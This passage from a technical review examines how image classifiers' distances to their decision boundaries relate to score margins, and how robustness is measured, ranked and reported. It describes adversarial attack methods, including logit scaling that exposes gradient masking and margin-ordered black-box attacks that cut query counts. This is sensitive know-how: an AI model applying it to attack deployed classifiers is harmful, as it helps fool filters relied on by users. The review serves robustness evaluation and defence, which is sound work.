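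Ngnawé and colleagues also used the margins to estimate robust accuracy. They attacked a random sample of 500 test images, found the margin cut-off that best reproduced the sample's robust accuracy, and counted the correctly classified images above that cut-off in the whole test set. The estimates were close to the AutoAttack results for the networks with a high τ and poor for the other two. Even with samples of 300 images, the average error was below two percentage points in most cases. The method may reduce the number of images that need to be attacked by less than this suggests, because attacking 300 random images and reporting the result directly gives an average error of about 2.3 points if the true robust accuracy is 50%.

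An attacker could also try to avoid such a detector. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the adversarial examples from their distance measurements had very small score margins, so the cut-off would flag almost all of them. But those examples lie just across the boundary, and an attack that continues past it, like the one by Biggio and colleagues, could produce an altered image with a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed to fool the detector to later work.

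### Where the link is weak

Both weak networks came from training methods that directly increase distances to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues attribute DI0 to Ding and colleagues, who wrote *MMA Training*, and XU80 to Xu and colleagues. (The main results table credits DI0 to a different group, but the text and a later table credit Ding.) Ordinary adversarial training uses the same budget for every image, whereas *MMA Training* tries to maximize each image's distance from the boundary. Increasing that distance does not guarantee that the score margin will grow with it.

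This explanation is plausible but rests on two networks. A network trained with Ding's method against L2 perturbations had a τ of 0.66. This was the lowest of the ten L2 networks but close to the next lowest, 0.69, so enlarging distances directly does not always break the link. Low robustness is not the cause either, since XU80 had a robust accuracy of 64%, higher than most of the networks with a strong link.

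Ngnawé and colleagues calculated the exact distance from the boundary in feature space, without assuming that the weight vectors of the classes are equally far apart. This raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80, so most of the mismatch must arise before the last layer. The earlier layers seem to stretch distances by different amounts around different images.

Those layers still preserve much of the information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to take an image's features and predict its distance to the decision boundary, using 5,000 training images with measured distances. They call the prediction a pseudo-margin.

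| Network and score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI0, score margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| DI0, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| XU80, score margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| XU80, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The pseudo-margin was much better than the score margin, though worse than the plain score margin of a typical network in the study. As with Raina and Gales's detector, the features contained information about distance that the scores did not show.

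Long training could also weaken the link. If training continues after the network has fitted every training image, the features of each class tend to contract towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Images of the same class would then have nearly the same score margin, even if their distances to the decision boundary differed. Ngnawé and colleagues raise this risk but note that the contraction is never quite complete in practice.

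In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to counter this effect in a network that classifies microscope slides of lung tumours. They gave more weight to slides with small score margins and added terms to the training loss that shape the features. Kendall's τ, which measured how well the features and the logits agree, was 0.88 on the training slides but 0.64 on the validation slides. These figures don't show how well either the features or the logits track distances between images. The validation figure is also uncertain because there were only 143 slides in total.

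### Giving more weight to the nearest images

Some researchers have used closeness to the boundary to improve adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit adversarial examples of every training image. As training proceeds, more images become hard to attack, and they can outweigh the few that are still easy to attack. Their method, GAIRAT, therefore gives more weight to images near the boundary.

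GAIRAT estimates closeness by counting the steps κ that PGD takes before the network misclassifies the image, up to a maximum of K. One of its weight functions is

weight = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where λ is a setting. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1, one that flips after five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has less than 0.0001. The method then rescales the weights within each batch of images. It begins with equal weights, because distances mean little before the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

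On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy from 46.7% to 53.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one point. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then made one change to the attack, multiplying the network's logits by 10 before the softmax while computing the perturbation. This changes the gradient that the attack follows but not the network's answers.

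The table compares robust accuracy with and without the scaling. PGD+ is a stronger attack that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. The figures without scaling come from Zhang and colleagues, and those with scaling come from Hitaj and colleagues.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| 20-step PGD, logits × 10 | 52.6% | 43.9% |
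| PGD+ | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| PGD+, logits × 10 | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Scaling weakened the attack on the network with standard adversarial training but strengthened it on GAIRAT. A fair comparison uses each network's lowest accuracy, which is 46.1% for standard adversarial training and 43.3% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT is then about three points worse, although it had appeared seven points better. It still offers some protection, but Hitaj and colleagues conclude that much of its reported robustness came from gradient masking. Running ordinary PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem, since even 200 steps had barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

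Scaling the logits could help an attack by concentrating it on the most promising wrong class. An attack that uses the training loss pushes an image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to each class's softmax probability. If there are nine wrong classes, one with a logit of 0.5 and eight with 0.3, the leading wrong class gets only 13% of the push. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 48%.

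Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT is less robust to some attacks than to others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trace this weakness to the step count. They describe an image that ordinary PGD failed to flip in 50 steps because it stalled after about 14. A version with momentum and adjustable step sizes flipped the image at about that point. GAIRAT would have treated the image as safe and given it almost no weight. GAIRAT's robust accuracy was also well below that of standard adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

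The step count is a crude measure of distance even when PGD works well. In one of GAIRAT's experiments, each step could change a pixel by 2/255 and the total change could not exceed 8/255, so four steps in the same direction reach the limit. An image that is first misclassified at the ninth step is therefore not necessarily farther from the boundary than one first misclassified at the fifth, but it gets a much smaller weight.

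Wang and colleagues propose replacing the step count with a probability margin, the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the others. They calculate it for either the original image or its adversarial version, and report better results than GAIRAT against a range of attacks. The probability margin varies continuously, and calculating it for the original image requires no attack. However, it identifies the images nearest the boundary only if scores track distances in that network. Reweighting could itself weaken this link. An image with almost no weight has little effect on training, so its score margin may stay low even if the boundary is far away. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test any networks trained with GAIRAT, so this remains a conjecture.

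### Choosing which images to attack during training

Generating adversarial examples takes most of the time in adversarial training, so several groups have tried generating them for only some images. If the images near the boundary matter most, choosing images with small margins should work better than choosing at random.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of the images in each training batch, choosing them at random with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of the score margin. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.3%, compared with 30.2% when every image was equally likely to be chosen and 38.0% when they attacked all the images. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 91.3%, 89.0% and 91.1%. Training on CIFAR-10 took 199 minutes instead of 256.

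Asante and colleagues found no such benefit in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier when they attacked 20% of each batch. The table adds their results for three other datasets, measured as robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives results for their own method, which chooses the images whose logits change most under harmless alterations.

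| | All images | Random 20% | Chosen by margin | Least stable 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.9% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.1% | 32.0% | 31.9% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 10.2% | 12.8% | 18.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.8% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 12.9% |

Choosing by margin helped on CIFAR-100, made almost no difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and hurt on Tiny-ImageNet. The two papers used similar networks and the same training budget on CIFAR-10, so their results conflict.

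Both sets of figures are open to doubt. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, a network with no adversarial training kept 11.6% accuracy under attack. Asante and colleagues measured 0% for such a network, and Crawford and colleagues measured 0.7% at the same budget, so the attack that Ye and colleagues used may have been too weak. In the experiment by Asante and colleagues, margin-based selection took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, while attacking every image took 19 minutes. Calculating a margin takes only one forward pass, so their version of the method may have differed from the original or run inefficiently.

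Raina and Gales tried a similar experiment with their detector, further training a standard network on adversarial examples made from part of a CIFAR-10 validation set. Choosing the images that the detector rated most attackable gave a more robust network than choosing those the network was most uncertain about, or choosing at random, whatever share of the images they used. Attacking 40% of the images gave most of the benefit. Like the results for the least stable images, this suggests that a network's uncertainty is not the best guide to which images to train on. But none of these experiments measured how far the chosen images were from the boundary.

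## What the differences between inputs mean for robustness scores

Robust accuracy is usually a single percentage, such as 70% at a budget of 8/255. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose distance to the boundary is greater than the budget. It doesn't show how far above or below the budget each distance is, so two networks with the same robust accuracy can have very different distances. Which network is safer depends on the attacker's budget and on whether the attacker can choose the input.

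### From distances to a curve

Take the boundary distance of every test input, with zero for inputs that the network already misclassifies. Scionis and colleagues define the robustness–perturbation curve as the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of inputs).

The curve of robust accuracy against ε equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0, never rises as ε grows, and reaches zero at the largest distance in the test set. The drop between two values of ε is the share of inputs whose distances lie between them, so the curve shows the whole distribution of distances, and robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on it.

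The area under the curve equals the mean distance. With ten inputs, an input at distance 7 adds 0.1 to the height of the curve from 0 to 7, which adds 0.7 to the area. The sum of these areas over all ten inputs is the mean.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) drew curves of accuracy against perturbation size ε by searching over ε with fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack finds one distance per input, and those distances give the whole curve. Each distance is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so the measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it.

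### Ten inputs and two networks

Suppose two networks classify the same ten images, with these L-infinity distances in grey levels (255ths):

- Network A: 0, 1, 2, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15
- Network B: 0, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9, 9, 9

Each network misclassifies one image before any attack. The table gives their robust accuracy at several budgets.

| Budget (255ths) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
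|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Network B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

In a test at 4/255, B scores 90% and A scores 70%. At 8/255, A still scores 70%, but B drops to 30%. A's score is the same in both tests because none of its distances lie between 2 and 9 grey levels. Neither test shows that a change of one or two grey levels is enough to flip A's prediction on two of the images it classifies correctly.

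Summary statistics disagree in the same way:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Median distance | 10.5 | 7 |
| Third-smallest distance (30th percentile) | 2 | 6 |
| Smallest distance among correctly classified images | 1 | 5 |
| Mean reciprocal distance, correctly classified images | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A does better on the mean and the median, and B does better on the other three rows, so a competition scored by mean distance would rank A above B. The choice of statistic has mattered in practice. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that they won a 2018 competition with a mean L2 distance 11.4% above the runner-up's.

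The last row uses "attackability", Sridhar's (2026) term in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* for the reciprocal of an input's smallest successful perturbation. The nearest inputs dominate the average. A's images at distances 1 and 2 contribute 1.5 of its total of 2.1, and the other seven contribute 0.6. Taking the reciprocal of each average gives the harmonic mean distance, which is 4.3 grey levels for A and 6.9 for B.

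The measure is useful only for images that the network classifies correctly, because a misclassified image has a distance of zero, and the reciprocal of zero is infinite. Sridhar adds 10⁻⁸ to every distance to avoid dividing by zero, but one misclassified image among ten would still push the average to about 10 million for either network.

Sridhar's results show how a few very large distances can distort a mean. His network identifies birds by first scoring 312 attributes, such as whether the beak is curved, and he measures distances between lists of attribute scores, not between images. A change in training raised the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to more than 4,200. But the scores run from 0 to 1, so no two valid lists can be more than √312, or 17.7, apart. Any increase beyond 17.7 adds no protection but greatly raises the mean distance. It hardly affects the mean reciprocal,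 because the reciprocal of 17.7 is already close to zero.

### Errors with and without an attack

Robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, has two parts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues write it as

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Networks A and B both have a natural error of 10%, but at ε = 8/255, A has a boundary error of 20% and B has one of 60%.

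Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. In an example by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned every stripe has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50%, and because it has no boundary, its robust error is also 50%.

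Boundary error leaves out misclassified inputs near the boundary. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) includes them in its "boundary susceptibility probability", which is the chance that some perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This measure therefore uses the prediction-change definition of distance. At 8/255, A's susceptibility is 30% if the image it misclassifies is 3 grey levels from the boundary and 20% if the image is 12 levels away, while its robust error is 30% in both cases.

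Susceptibility depends only on the classifier, the budget and the inputs, so an experimenter could estimate it from unlabelled images. Zhang, Peng and Yang proved that, with two classes, it also largely determines the damage an attacker can do. Let E₀ be the amount by which the classifier's natural error exceeds the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve. Let E be the amount by which its robust error exceeds that same minimum, and let B be its susceptibility. Then

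(E₀ + B)/2 ≤ E ≤ E₀ + B.

The upper limit holds because an attack can add errors only on susceptible inputs. The factor of one half in the lower limit comes from ambiguous inputs. A susceptible input always counts as an error under attack, since the attacker can obtain either label. Without an attack, the best possible classifier gets that input wrong at most half the time, so the excess error on it is at least one half.

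They also found that how quickly the unavoidable part of this excess shrinks with the budget r depends on how common ambiguous inputs are. Suppose the probability of each label changes at a limited rate as the input changes. If the share of inputs with a label probability within t of one half is at most proportional to t, the best classifier's excess error in the worst case is proportional to r. If that share can be as large as a multiple of √t, the excess shrinks only as r^0.75, so halving the budget reduces it by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2. This connects ambiguity with vulnerability in the best possible classifier, but a trained network's boundary may be elsewhere.

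### Where the leading networks stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests adversarially robust networks with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, at one perturbation budget per category. The table splits the results for the leading network in each category, taken from the 2025 *RobustBench* model list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The last row shows a standard network for comparison.

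| Category | Wrong without an attack | Right, but flipped within the budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 4.5% | 10.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 24.8% | 32.6% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 21.4% | 18.9% | 59.7% |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, 8/255 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 0.0% |

The L-infinity leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still ranked first in mid-2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The ImageNet lead is less certain, because *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.1% for a network ranked third on the RobustBench list with 58.9%.

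On ImageNet, more than half of the leading model's robust error comes from images it misclassifies without any attack. Moving the boundary away from correctly classified images could therefore remove less than half of the error at this budget. On CIFAR-10, boundary error makes up about three-quarters of the total in the L-infinity category.

Models with nearly the same robust accuracy can differ in their accuracy on unaltered images. Two neighbouring entries in the CIFAR-10 list, a large convolutional network and a vision transformer, have robust accuracies of 57.61% and 57.58% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On unaltered images, the transformer is 91.7% accurate and the convolutional network is 85.7% accurate. Attacks within the budget therefore lower the transformer's accuracy by 34 percentage points and the convolutional network's by 28. The transformer is still the better choice if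 attacks are rare or very weak. The list does not show how the two models compare at budgets above 8/255.

The scores also depend on which attacks are used. Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% for their training method in 2019, but RobustBench lists their network at 53.1%. To limit such overestimates, Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, respond randomly or run an optimisation for each input, because these features often hinder attacks without making the network much more robust. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular network if those attacks lower its score.

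### How close the measured curve is to the true one

A curve based on one attack may be too high at some budgets and accurate at others. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà and colleagues, describes AttackBench, a benchmark that addresses this by running many attacks against the same networks. It covers 102 attacks, nine networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Keeping the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each input gives the lowest available curve for each network. Scionis and colleagues call this curve the "attack frontier".

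An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to this frontier. Let M be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. In the version that Scionis and colleagues use,

optimality = (ρ(0)·M − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·M − area under the frontier),

with both areas measured from 0 to M. Here ρ(0) is the ordinary accuracy, so ρ(0)·M is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier scores 1. Subtracting from ρ(0)·M also allows for differences in ordinary accuracy, which would otherwise make areas for different networks hard to compare. AttackBench averages an attack's scores over all the networks to rank it.

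Suppose an attack on network A finds the correct distance for every image except the two most vulnerable, for which it finds 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2. The area under its curve is then 9.3 instead of 8.7. Since M is 15 and ρ(0) is 0.9, the optimality is (13.5 − 9.3)/(13.5 − 8.7), or 0.875. At 8/255 the attack still gives the correct robust accuracy of 70%, so a test at that budget alone would not reveal the error.

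The same error may barely lower the index if one image is unusually far from the boundary. If A's farthest image were at 115 instead of 15, this attack would score 0.993. A high average optimality therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack measures the most vulnerable inputs well.

Scionis and colleagues used the index to choose combinations of attacks, then compared them with AutoAttack on 13 networks they hadn't used to make the choice. At the usual L2 budgets, their largest combination gave robust accuracies that were on average 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's. For one ImageNet network, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the usual L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The published L-infinity scores therefore seem close to the lowest that current gradient-based attacks can reach, while some L2 scores are too high.

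### How rankings change with the budget and the norm

The reversal between networks A and B also happens with real networks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet networks tested under the L-infinity norm moved by at least two places.

These shifts in rank make the differences in robust accuracy seem larger than they are. At the usual L2 budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies between 58% and 77%, so a change of a few points could move a network several places. Some of the reordering may also come from very small budgets, where the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images, or from large ones, where every network classifies few images correctly under attack.

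One pair of networks changes order much as A and B do. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 71% accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together kept 59%, but the order reversed at larger budgets. Under the L-infinity norm, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that changed order beyond the usual budget of 8/255 or 4/255, so a lead at that budget mostly persisted at larger ones.

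To rank networks without choosing a budget, they divide the area under each network's curve by the area under a "defense frontier", which uses the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves for each input. For the two networks whose curves cross, this ratio is 60.4% for the one trained against three norms, which trailed by 12 points at the usual budget, and 59.5% for the other.

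Because each area is a mean distance, the index ranks networks by mean distance. If A and B rank the ten images in the same order, the defense frontier has a mean of 9.5, and the index is 92% for A and 68% for B. A scores much higher even though it has the two most vulnerable images. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show whether a network is stronger at small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

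Changing the norm affects the order even more. The table gives the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by this index.

| Trained against | Pixel count (L0) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best network under the L-infinity norm ranks in the bottom half under the other three. No network trained against several norms at once ranked near the top under all of them. The networks also differ in size and training data, so the norm used in training does not explain every difference in rank.

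A full curve takes a lot of computation, but one computed with fewer passes is sometimes enough to reject a network, because more attacks can only lower a curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes per image is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, it will stay below after more attacks on the new network. Scionis and colleagues give an example under the L-infinity norm. This assumes the established network's curve is final, although a better attack might lower that one too.

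### Attackers who can choose the input

Robust accuracy measures how well a model resists an attacker who has to change the classification of a given input, such as a photograph of one particular person. The test set represents the inputs that the attacker might be given. Other attackers can choose which input to use. A spammer with a hundred versions of an advertisement needs only one to get past the filter, so the relevant distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of the hundred.

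Against such an attacker, network B is safer than A at small budgets. At 4/255, the attacker can flip two of the images that A classifies correctly and none of those that B classifies correctly. At 8/255, the attacker can flip at least one image for either network, and A's higher robust accuracy only means that fewer of its images can be flipped.

For the leading CIFAR-10 network, a perturbation budget of 8/255 is enough to flip 21% of the images it classifies correctly (20.0 of 93.7 percentage points). If an attacker with full knowledge of the network can choose from three correctly classified images drawn at random, the chance that at least one will flip is 51%. With ten images, it is 91%.

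The attacker still has to find the vulnerable images, and trying every one can take many queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who see a network's output probabilities but not its weights, and who want to use as few queries as possible. They started with 1,000 images and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. One attacker worked through the images in random order. A second began with the images that had the smallest gap between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities, which equals the score margin when the image is correctly classified. The table gives the average number of queries for each, and for an attacker who knew in advance which images would take the fewest queries.

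| Adversarial examples wanted | Random order | Smallest margin first | Cheapest first, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,005 | 1,070 | 34 |
| 20 | 51,325 | 1,170 | 119 |
| 50 | 130,284 | 1,765 | 581 |
| 100 | 261,883 | 3,502 | 2,002 |

Ordering the images by score margin saved 96% of the queries for the first ten examples and 99% for the first hundred. Finding the margins probably took 1,000 of the 1,070 queries, one for each image, which would leave about 70 for the attacks.

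A two-phase attack needed even fewer queries. Suya and colleagues first made adversarial examples for their own networks and tried each one once on the target, starting with the images that had needed the fewest PGD steps. They then attacked the remaining images directly, in order of score margin. They needed 20 queries to get the first ten successful examples, compared with 24,054 in random order.

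That comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing images well. The random attacker made a full attack on each image before moving to the next, while the two-phase attacker tried a low-query attack on every image first. When both attackers used only the low-query attack, ten successes took 20 queries in the chosen order and 101 in a random order. Choosing the images therefore saved about 80% of the queries at this stage, and the rest of the saving came from postponing the high-query attacks.

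Score margins were much less useful on a standard ImageNet network, where the attacker had 100 images and had to make the network assign each one a particular wrong class. Attacking the images in order of margin took 32,490 queries to reach the first success, while random order took 22,178, although using the margins saved queries when the attacker wanted five or ten successes. Suya and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to natural images, so its scores on them were a poor guide to how hard they were to attack. The two-phase attack still found its first adversarial example in 28 queries, compared with 15,046 for a random order.

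An image can be close to the boundary and still take many queries if the attacker has trouble estimating the gradient, so the number of queries is not the same as boundary distance. But the number of queries is what matters to an attacker who pays for each one or risks detection, and an average over all images greatly overstates how many the easiest images need. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, for example, the images that needed a direct attack took 933 queries each on average, while the tenth of them that needed the fewest took an average of 51.

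### What to report

A robustness result should let readers work out how a network would perform at other perturbation budgets and against an attacker who chooses which inputs to perturb. The following rules would make that possible.

1. State how many inputs were in the test and how the experimenters chose them. The choice of source images can shift success rates by several points, and even a fixed random sample can be off. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on a quarter of the CIFAR images and reports scores about half a point above RobustBench's. When comparing networks, use the same inputs for all of them.

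2. Give ordinary accuracy alongside robust accuracy. The difference between them is the boundary error, and readers can then see how much of the robust error needs no attack.

3. Say whether misclassified inputs count as zero or are left out. Leaving out the one image that network A gets wrong raises its mean distance from 8.7 to 9.7.

4. Give the number of failed attacks and say how they count. If no attack had flipped A's farthest image, leaving it out would lower the mean from 8.7 to 8.0, while counting it as infinite would keep the median at 10.5.

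5. Plot the whole curve, and include budgets well below the usual one. If there is room for only a few numbers, give robust accuracy at a small, a usual and a large budget.

6. Report the low tail as well as the median. The 1st, 5th and 10th percentiles among correctly classified inputs would show what an attacker who can choose would find. Percentiles over all inputs can be uninformative here. The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of images, so its 5th percentile over all inputs is zero. With 1,000 inputs, the 1st percentile depends on only about ten of them, so these inputs deserve extra attacks.

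7. Measure distances in more than one norm, including at least one that the network was not trained against.

8. Name the attacks, their software and the number of passes, and publish the smallest distance found for each input. Other researchers could then add new attacks later, lower the curve where they find smaller perturbations, and calculate whichever statistic suits the attacker they have in mind.
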